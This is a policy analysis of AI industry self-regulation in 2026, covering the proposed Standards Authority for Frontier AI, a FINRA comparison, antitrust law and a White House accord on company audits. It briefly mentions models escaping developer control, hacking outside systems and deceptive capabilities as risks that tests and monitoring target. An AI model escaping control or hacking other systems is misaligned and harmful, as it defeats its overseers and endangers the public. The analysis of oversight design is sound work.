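Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and published three conditions for joining. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined a frontier model as a large-scale model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can do a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, that definition would admit only a company about to overtake everyone else, so the members had to interpret it for each newcomer, and they had just as much discretion over what counted as a "strong commitment".

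Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members, and it still had the same six in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, Canada's Cohere and all the Chinese developers were not members. It is not clear from the published conditions whether any of them applied.

The Forum cannot compel anyone to do anything. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models, and it publishes papers on topics such as how to test for those capabilities. Its influence comes mostly from the standing of its members. Wei and colleagues heard that officials tend to treat an association's position as the industry's, so the Forum's six members can speak for the whole industry without consulting the rest of it.

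### How the plan for SAFA lost its public supervisor

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was then its chief executive, helped the idea of a stronger body gain support. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) predicted that a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities was probably only a few years away. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body first, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described how it would work.

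Developers would pay for the authority and would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test the models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States, including a foreign or open-weight one. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The authority could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

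Developers had a commercial reason to want such a body, since a standing body with known tests would at least be predictable. In June a US export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

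People who rarely agree about regulation responded favourably to the proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella as a supporter and reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises US securities markets.

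By September that version had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributed this to a lack of sufficient support inside the administration for a draft executive order. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have swayed officials. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Asking three companies to settle the rules for a whole sector is a small step towards what Schmitter called corporatism, though the government gave them no formal monopoly.

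The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed such a body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for slower AI development. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Five days later all three signed the White House accord, a separate voluntary agreement.

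Most of what is public about SAFA's design comes from the unnamed sources in that second report. Other outlets repeated it, and Stan wrote that hers had not verified it independently. On that account, SAFA would do four things:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the voluntary promises that developers have already made into specific practices;
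- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests them, but some in the group doubted it had the resources. CAISI had also weakened politically. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months, amid a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI.

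A news aggregator reported that SAFA formally launched in October 2026, but by early December neither the three companies nor a major news outlet had confirmed it. By then Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work and become chair of Google DeepMind, which gave him more time for policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support voluntary AI principles that King Charles had convened companies to write, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles are separate from SAFA and do not aim to shape future regulation.

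### Who would define the frontier

SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reported that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. SAFA's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not decided who could become a member.

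How much this matters depends on whether a developer outside the first round can take part in writing the standards. If only companies whose models need testing can be members, a developer below the threshold avoids the tests but has no say in the standards behind them. Two years later, its new model might exceed the threshold and face procedures that its largest competitors had designed around their own products and already paid to adopt. If any developer can join, the threshold decides only who bears the cost of testing, and the arrangement is much less objectionable.

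The label also has commercial value. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". A bank choosing between two models might treat a SAFA test as a mark of quality and buy the tested model, even if no rule barred the other.

Meta's absence is weak evidence that it was excluded, because Zuckerberg might well refuse a seat. The Forum accepted Meta as a frontier developer in 2024, but he has since rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported.

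Cohere's complaint is more telling, because the company wants rules and wants to help write them. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote on 13 September that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said AI needed guardrails and the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". The Straits Times reported his remarks in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits companies to common technical standards and some independent testing. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed it, but Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere's signature supports Gomez's claim that he accepts standards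 but objects to who is writing them.

The evidence does not support the word "cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, and SAFA has published no standard that could be checked for that effect. Gomez also sells models in competition with all three companies. But a narrower criticism is correct. Three competitors began to design an institution that might later govern their rivals, and they had published no way for those rivals to join.

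### The case for starting small

Much of the founders' case comes from Hassabis's plan. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably detect a dangerous model, so a voluntary trial lets testers discard unreliable tests before the law makes them compulsory. He wanted the body running within months, and three companies can agree faster than thirty. The three also have the models that most need testing, the engineers who understand those models and the money to run large-scale tests. Leaving smaller developers out of the first round spares them the expense of unproven tests.

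These are good reasons to begin by testing a few companies' models, but weaker reasons for letting only those companies write the tests, since a small developer or a university laboratory could comment on a draft without submitting a model. A first round without most open-weight developers would also miss part of the danger that Hassabis gave as a reason for acting. He warned that within 18 months open-source models could contain advanced cyber capabilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones, beyond any government's control. Kahn reported in the same month that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, almost equalled the best American models. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Musk has suggested a wider group, in which the leading American companies, including Meta, and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models.

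More open ways of writing standards already exist. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, announced work on a framework for managing frontier AI risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join, and the group will decide by consensus. OpenAI supports another effort, Appia, which will write open specifications that third parties can use to check AI systems against international standards (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). Cohere could join ANSI's group without its competitors' permission, but consensus is slow, and an open invitation comes with no funding for participants' time, a problem civil society groups met in Brussels.

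### What FINRA has and SAFA would lack

The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates brokers in the United States and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a self-regulatory organisation, but public law limits how far the industry can control it.

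Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has to join FINRA, so a broker cannot escape the rules by staying out. FINRA's choice of members is also limited, because it has to apply published standards to each applicant, and an applicant it rejects can appeal to the SEC. FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on the board, and they reserve elected industry seats for small, mid-sized and large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot take them all. FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves or rejects most of them. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's penalties.

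| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary testing, which could become a condition of selling in the US | Undecided |
| Board | More public than industry members; seats for small firms | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | No division of seats reported |
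| Public supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, if testing becomes compulsory | None set out |

Under the reported plan, SAFA would have no public supervisor, and no law obliges a developer to join or obey it. The founders could still write the independent majority into SAFA's charter without anyone's permission. Reports from September focus on who might lead the body. The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the working group had not approached everyone on its list. It had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm a16z and a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*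 (2026).

FINRA has drawn criticism despite its safeguards. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has accused it of serving the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year it could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct, and none of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. But Bennett's complaint about fines applies more strongly to SAFA, which has not announced any penalties.

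Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary standards but wanted independent audits of compliance and a clear plan for making the standards mandatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone is also responsible for fixing the problems they find. The auditors also might not be independent, because if developers fund SAFA and SAFA decides who is qualified to audit them, the developers can influence the choice of auditors without making it themselves.

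### Why an independent majority may not be enough

The number of votes needed to pass a standard can matter as much as the number of independent members. On a hypothetical board of nine, for example, developers might hold four seats and independent members five.

If a standard needs six votes, the five independent members cannot pass one alone. The four developers can block any standard by voting together, but they need two independent votes to pass one.

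If a standard needs only a simple majority of five, the independent members can pass a strict rule even if every developer objects. But the developers need just one independent vote to pass a weak rule of their own, so who chooses and pays the independent members becomes very important.

A six-vote threshold would stop developers from passing a standard with only one ally, and a founder might offer it to reassure the public. It would also let developers block any change to existing practice. Cutting the developers to three seats would remove that veto, because the other six members could then reach the threshold without them.

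The example assumes that developers vote as a bloc, which real ones might not do. It also assumes that the members described as independent are independent of the developers. One reported candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. He might judge every case on its merits, but a charter would need to state whether someone in his position counts as independent.

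### What the five companies ask for in public

SAFA's founders have each asked for more public authority than SAFA would have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Who would check or stop a model | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test models and block dangerous releases | Detailed rules for assessors' independence, including random assignment |
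| OpenAI | A strengthened CAISI as the central tester; no position on whether it could halt a release | One of three things every state law should require |
| Google | A Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), paid for by industry and supervised by government | Annual, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023 paper) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Part of the licensing scheme |
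| Meta | No review before release; companies would give government partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned |

Google's FARO is the closest to Hassabis's proposal, though it is less strict with developers. Hassabis wanted an independent body to test the models and, later, to keep those that failed off the US market. Under Google's paper, developers would themselves certify any significantly more capable model to FARO before releasing it. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a developer with a lax process could pass by following it. FARO would have a public supervisor, which SAFA lacks, so Google is asking the government for a supervised body while helping to build SAFA without the government.

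OpenAI set out its position in a federal blueprint on 2 June 2026, one day after the White House issued an executive order on AI (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). It has since backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to give outside evaluators access to their development work. Altman has also argued for an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's preference for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could stop a release from its first day.

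Anthropic has gone furthest in turning its position into law, but its draft bill is narrower than Amodei's comparison suggests. The company gave the draft to members of Congress in the autumn, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. Only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

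Meta takes a fundamentally different position. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Government officials with early access would learn what a model can do, but would have no power to act on it.

Four of the five companies therefore want a public body involved in testing, licensing or supervision, and the three behind SAFA are among them. That fits the view that SAFA is a stopgap for companies that could not get the supervised version. It could also fit a less generous reading, that a working industry body gives Congress a reason to do nothing. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, according to 李's summary, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. If a bill for public supervision reached a vote, the founders would have to support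 or oppose it, and their choice would help show which reading is right.

### How a safety standard can raise rivals' costs

Economists speak of raising rivals' costs when a company gains an advantage by making it more expensive for others to compete, even if its own costs also rise. Safety standards can do this because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. In another invented example, testing, security and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. The same rule might therefore force only the smaller company out of the market. Axios makes the same point about certification, saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that startups and open-source developers lack.

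The content of a standard can have this effect, as can the cost of complying with it. Suppose a rule requires developers to monitor how customers use a model, or to be able to switch it off. A company that runs the model on its own computers can comply, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot once others have copies. Such cases are hard to judge because there may be a sound safety reason for the rule.

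SAFA's plan to turn existing promises into specific practices needs watching because it resembles a tactic that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company's own practice becomes the rule for everyone. Most of their interviewees worried more about weak rules, but a standard could have both faults if it required little new from the companies that wrote it and still made it expensive for a newcomer to document compliance.

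### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law permits competitors to write standards together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually weigh a standard's benefits, such as safety and compatibility, against its harm to competition. They are much harsher on agreements to fix prices, to restrict output, or to shut out a competitor without good reason.

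The Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can recruit voters to keep a rival product out of a private safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. A manufacturer proposed changing the code to let builders run wiring through plastic pipe. Makers of steel pipe and their allies signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the association's 1980 meeting, and it was defeated by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, argued that this was political lobbying and therefore exempt from antitrust liability, but the Court disagreed. It accepted that private safety standards can be valuable when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

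SAFA would take a greater antitrust risk by coordinating a pause, as Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be able to do, than by writing a test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense because it rested on the claim that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed among themselves to delay their models could lose for the same reason, even if their fears were sincere.

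Without a public supervisor, SAFA also has less legal protection. Courts have held some conduct by stock exchanges immune from antitrust suits because Congress had assigned the SEC to supervise it. A private body with no supervisor could not use that defence. A 2004 law offers more limited help to standards organisations that are open, balance interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards before condemning them, and an organisation that notifies the government in advance faces actual damages instead of triple damages. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

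Several design choices would answer much of Gomez's objection, though some would make SAFA slower or costlier to run:

- **Open membership.** Any developer that met published conditions could join, whether or not its models needed testing, and a rejected applicant could appeal to someone outside SAFA.
- **An outside threshold.** CAISI or a panel with no stake in the market could define which models are frontier models, so that the founders did not draw the line around their competitors or themselves.
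- **Seats for smaller and open-weight developers.** FINRA reserves seats by size of firm, and Hassabis's plan already includes the open-source community.
- **Standards for results.** A rule could specify how hard it must be to misuse a model and leave the method to the developer, which would give open-weight companies a chance to find their own.
- **Drafts with reasons.** SAFA could publish each draft, take comments and explain why it rejected the main objections.
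- **Costs that rise with size.** Fees could depend on revenue, and small companies could be exempt from the most expensive duties.

According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. This removes most of the burden on startups, but it would also exempt a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, provided someone had paid to test its model.

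## The White House accord: six companies and the federal government

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still planning SAFA when they signed a different agreement with the federal government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House, and he signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

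### Who wrote the text

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been lobbying the president on AI oversight since at least August. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a Politico article, describes a mid-August call between the two men, held at Trump's suggestion. Zuckerberg opposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, which Hassabis and some senior officials supported. He also urged Trump to choose regulators who shared the president's relaxed approach to innovation. David Sacks had proposed something lighter, a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, which runs its own age ratings. Politico reported that such calls from executives had become an informal but decisive part of White House decisions and sometimes stopped or changed an initiative at the last minute.

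The accord began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the lunch. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation there between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. They sat next to each other and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the main companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Huang helped win their support.

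Gold got the story from one source, and two others confirmed it. Five people familiar with the meeting then told Politico that Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets. In both accounts, the idea was Zuckerberg's, but neither shows how much the officials changed.

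Many more people attended the lunch than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir among the attendees who did not sign. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* reports that the heads of Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks also attended, and that the seating plan had Musk and Huang on either side of Trump. Everyone named in the two reports was a technology executive or a public official.

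Nvidia, known mainly for its chips, signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not. The accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but gives no criteria for deciding which companies those are.

The drafting comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than anything on record about the EU Code. Some senior officials had favoured a body that would test models before release. The head of a company whose models it would have tested argued against it to the president, the plan stalled, and the same executive then drafted the voluntary text that replaced it. It is uncertain whether the executive's argument stopped the plan. Trump had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With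 Embarrassing Mistake*, so he might have dropped the plan without a call from anyone. The industry was also divided, since the stricter plan had come from the head of Google DeepMind.

### What the companies promised

The accord has four layers of "controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces nearly all of the wording. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. CNA (2026) quotes the dates from the White House statement.

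| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
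| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that faults are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

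These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they apply to how a company is organised and do not set a safety standard for its models. The accord does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release or how often audits must take place. It also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", so they will fill most of these gaps themselves.

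If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed a third of a model's attempts to enter outside systems, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed it. The company would not have to delay a release in the meantime, tell the government, or warn another developer that relied on the same method.

### Who chooses the auditors and who sees their findings

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not commit the company to sharing them with the government, the other signatories or the public.

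The accord's design resembles the system for auditing American public companies, but it lacks important parts of that system. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the outside accountant. The law also barred the accountant from selling the company most kinds of consulting and created a public board to inspect accounting firms. Investors can read the accountant's opinion in the annual report. The AI accord includes such a committee but doesn't specify whether the committee or management picks the auditor. It has no rule on the auditor's other business with the company, no inspector of auditors and no published opinion.

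Independent directors may also have limited power. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked a release against his wishes could lose the seat at the next election. Evaluators have even less power, because the companies can limit their access or stop using them (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Anthropic's policy proposals include assigning assessors at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one, but the accord it signed has no such provision.

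Companies have a good reason to keep some findings private, since a report that explains how a safeguard failed could help somebody defeat it. That does not justify withholding everything, because a company could publish the auditor's name and fee, what the auditor had access to, and whether the controls passed without giving an attacker any useful detail.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the threat of prosecution

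On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton once chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. But his new task, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in super intelligence. The officials who follow up the accord therefore have a stated interest in speed and would not welcome a finding that called for a delay.

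Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, also joined the Force. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) gives the order of events. The FTC quietly opened an investigation of the AI industry, and Trump threatened developers with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Ferguson attended the signing of the accord, made the investigation public the next morning, and joined the Force a few days later. He is investigating several of the signatories.

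Austin reads the accord as a soft waiver of antitrust law, because it gives federal approval to regular meetings between competitors, though the administration can still prosecute coordination it dislikes. The investigation began weeks before the accord and the FTC may simply have been doing its job, so the order of events does not prove that the administration intended this. But the law supports part of Austin's argument, since a president's signature does not suspend the Sherman Act, and state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. That legal risk gives developers a reason to leave any agreed pause out of the safety standards they meet to write.

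The FTC could also give the accord some legal force, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one might be vulnerable. It would be much harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise of "robust" controls than that it missed a deadline. The decision to bring a case would rest with the FTC, whose chairman sits on the Force.

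### Earlier federal channels

The federal government had tried other ways of bringing outsiders into AI policy, and most of them admitted a wider range of people.

| Channel | Size | Who got in | What became of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | 7 companies in July 2023, 16 a year later | Developers that the White House approached | President Biden's order of October 2023 built on them; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
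| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 members at launch | People the secretary appointed: executives, academics, civil rights leaders, a governor and a mayor | It produced a framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024; the department ended all advisory committee memberships in January 2025 |
| Safety consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2024 | More than 200 organisations at launch | Organisations with relevant expertise that answered an open notice and signed a research agreement | Members advised on tests and guidance; a revised agreement in 2025 reportedly dropped references to safety and fairness |
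| Call for comments on the AI Action Plan, 2025 | More than 10,000 comments | Anyone | The government published the comments, then the plan in July 2025, with no individual replies |

The Homeland Security board had the most varied membership for its size. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft sat with the heads of civil rights organisations, who could question them directly. But the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose every member and deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Zuckerberg and Musk. Membership can change greatly when someone else chooses the participants. Two years later, Trump included both men but not the civil rights groups.

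The call for comments was the most open of the four but gave participants the least say. Because it was not a formal rule-making, officials had no duty to answer objections. Contributors whose ideas appeared in the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* could not tell whether their comments were the reason. The plan also applies mainly to government agencies, so even a successful comment would have placed few duties on developers.

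The 2023 commitments are the closest precedent for the accord. They covered more than the accord does, including outside security testing, protection of the trained models and public reports on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had disclosed. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points overall, but less than a fifth of those for protecting their models from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, so the scores probably understate compliance. The scores also show how little outsiders can learn when companies decide what to report.

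### CAISSI and its independence

The federal government's own testers could check what the companies report. They work at CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Government capture is a danger because the public relies on CAISSI to judge models on technical grounds, regardless of which findings the White House would prefer.

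The Associated Press reported on 8 November that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Its sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. CAISSI had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor had resigned, and the head of the parent institute had been filling in since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

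Critics told the agency that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The adapted version of Carpenter and Moss's test requires more than that possibility. CAISSI owed the public an independent technical judgement, which satisfies the first part, and the government set up an informal reporting line that could influence that judgement. But nobody has produced a finding that moved towards what the White House wanted. The new arrangement probably did not cause the centre's silence either, since the centre stopped publishing by August and the request to report to the White House seems to have come later.

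The evidence shows that the centre would find it hard to resist pressure, but not that pressure changed a result. Outsiders could not detect such a change without publication. The meeting of 3 December is an example. After AI companies had made discoveries that raised fears about encryption, the White House announced that its task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. That assessment may well be correct, but a bank that depends on encryption would want to see the analysis, preferably from someone other than the companies that made the discoveries.

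Others told the Associated Press that being close to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and because it is a small technical office deep inside the Commerce Department, even its excellent work can go unread by people with power. A CAISSI warning that Clayton's Force acted on might matter more than a published report that officials ignored.

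Britain's experience partly supports this. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister, and political attention helped it get money and staff. But it also published test results, so outsiders could see some of its work. If CAISSI were close to the president but didn't publish its results, it would be more useful to the president and harder for others to trust. It could have both political attention and published results if Congress gave its director a fixed term and required a public summary of each evaluation, with sensitive details removed.

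A director would also have to decide what CAISSI is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up internal evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. CAISSI could, for example, check a sample of the auditors' work, as the public board does for accounting firms, but the accord doesn't give it that role.

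### Employees, business users and the public

Several groups with a stake in the accord had no part in writing it. Some employees of AI companies gave their views in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees know things that regulators and campaign groups cannot easily find out, such as which tests a team skipped before a launch. A letter lets them speak together and makes it harder to retaliate against any one of them, but neither the companies nor the White House has to answer it.

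Employees can also resign, and one resignation seems to have had an effect. The Associated Press reported that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer left with a warning about the dangers of AI. It does not claim that the departure caused the changes, and many other things happened that month. An employee who resigns to be heard gives up the job and can do so only once. The accord also requires an internal team, which the signatories promised to "empower" without defining its powers. This team would give employees a better channel if its members could report directly to the board committee and were protected from dismissal.

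Companies that use AI models but don't develop them have sought a voice through America's AI Deployer Council. A hospital or an insurer has reasons to want stricter audits than a developer does, because it cannot inspect the model itself and may be liable when the model fails. But it may also want fast releases and low prices, so safety campaigners cannot rely on its support. The accord gives business customers no right to see the audits of products they have bought, although those with large contracts might get them by asking.

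Civil society groups have mostly had to comment afterwards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter. He argued that this brings secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His complaint has some support in the accord's text. The only dangers it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems, so a company could satisfy every auditor without examining discrimination. In Brussels, rights groups at least saw discrimination listed in a draft and could object when it was moved to the optional list.

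For most Americans, opinion polls have been the closest thing to taking part. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards were put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

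The 63 per cent figure needs some care because it combines two kinds of pause. Someone who objects to a data centre's demand for electricity and water might say yes without worrying about dangerous models. The Quinnipiac question is more informative because support remains very high even though it mentions a drawback, but respondents did not have to choose between designs. A supporter of the accord could argue that outside audits already amount to independent standards, while a critic could reply that a standard written by six companies is not independent. The polls show that Americans want more oversight than the president offers in his rhetoric, but they don't establish who should provide it.

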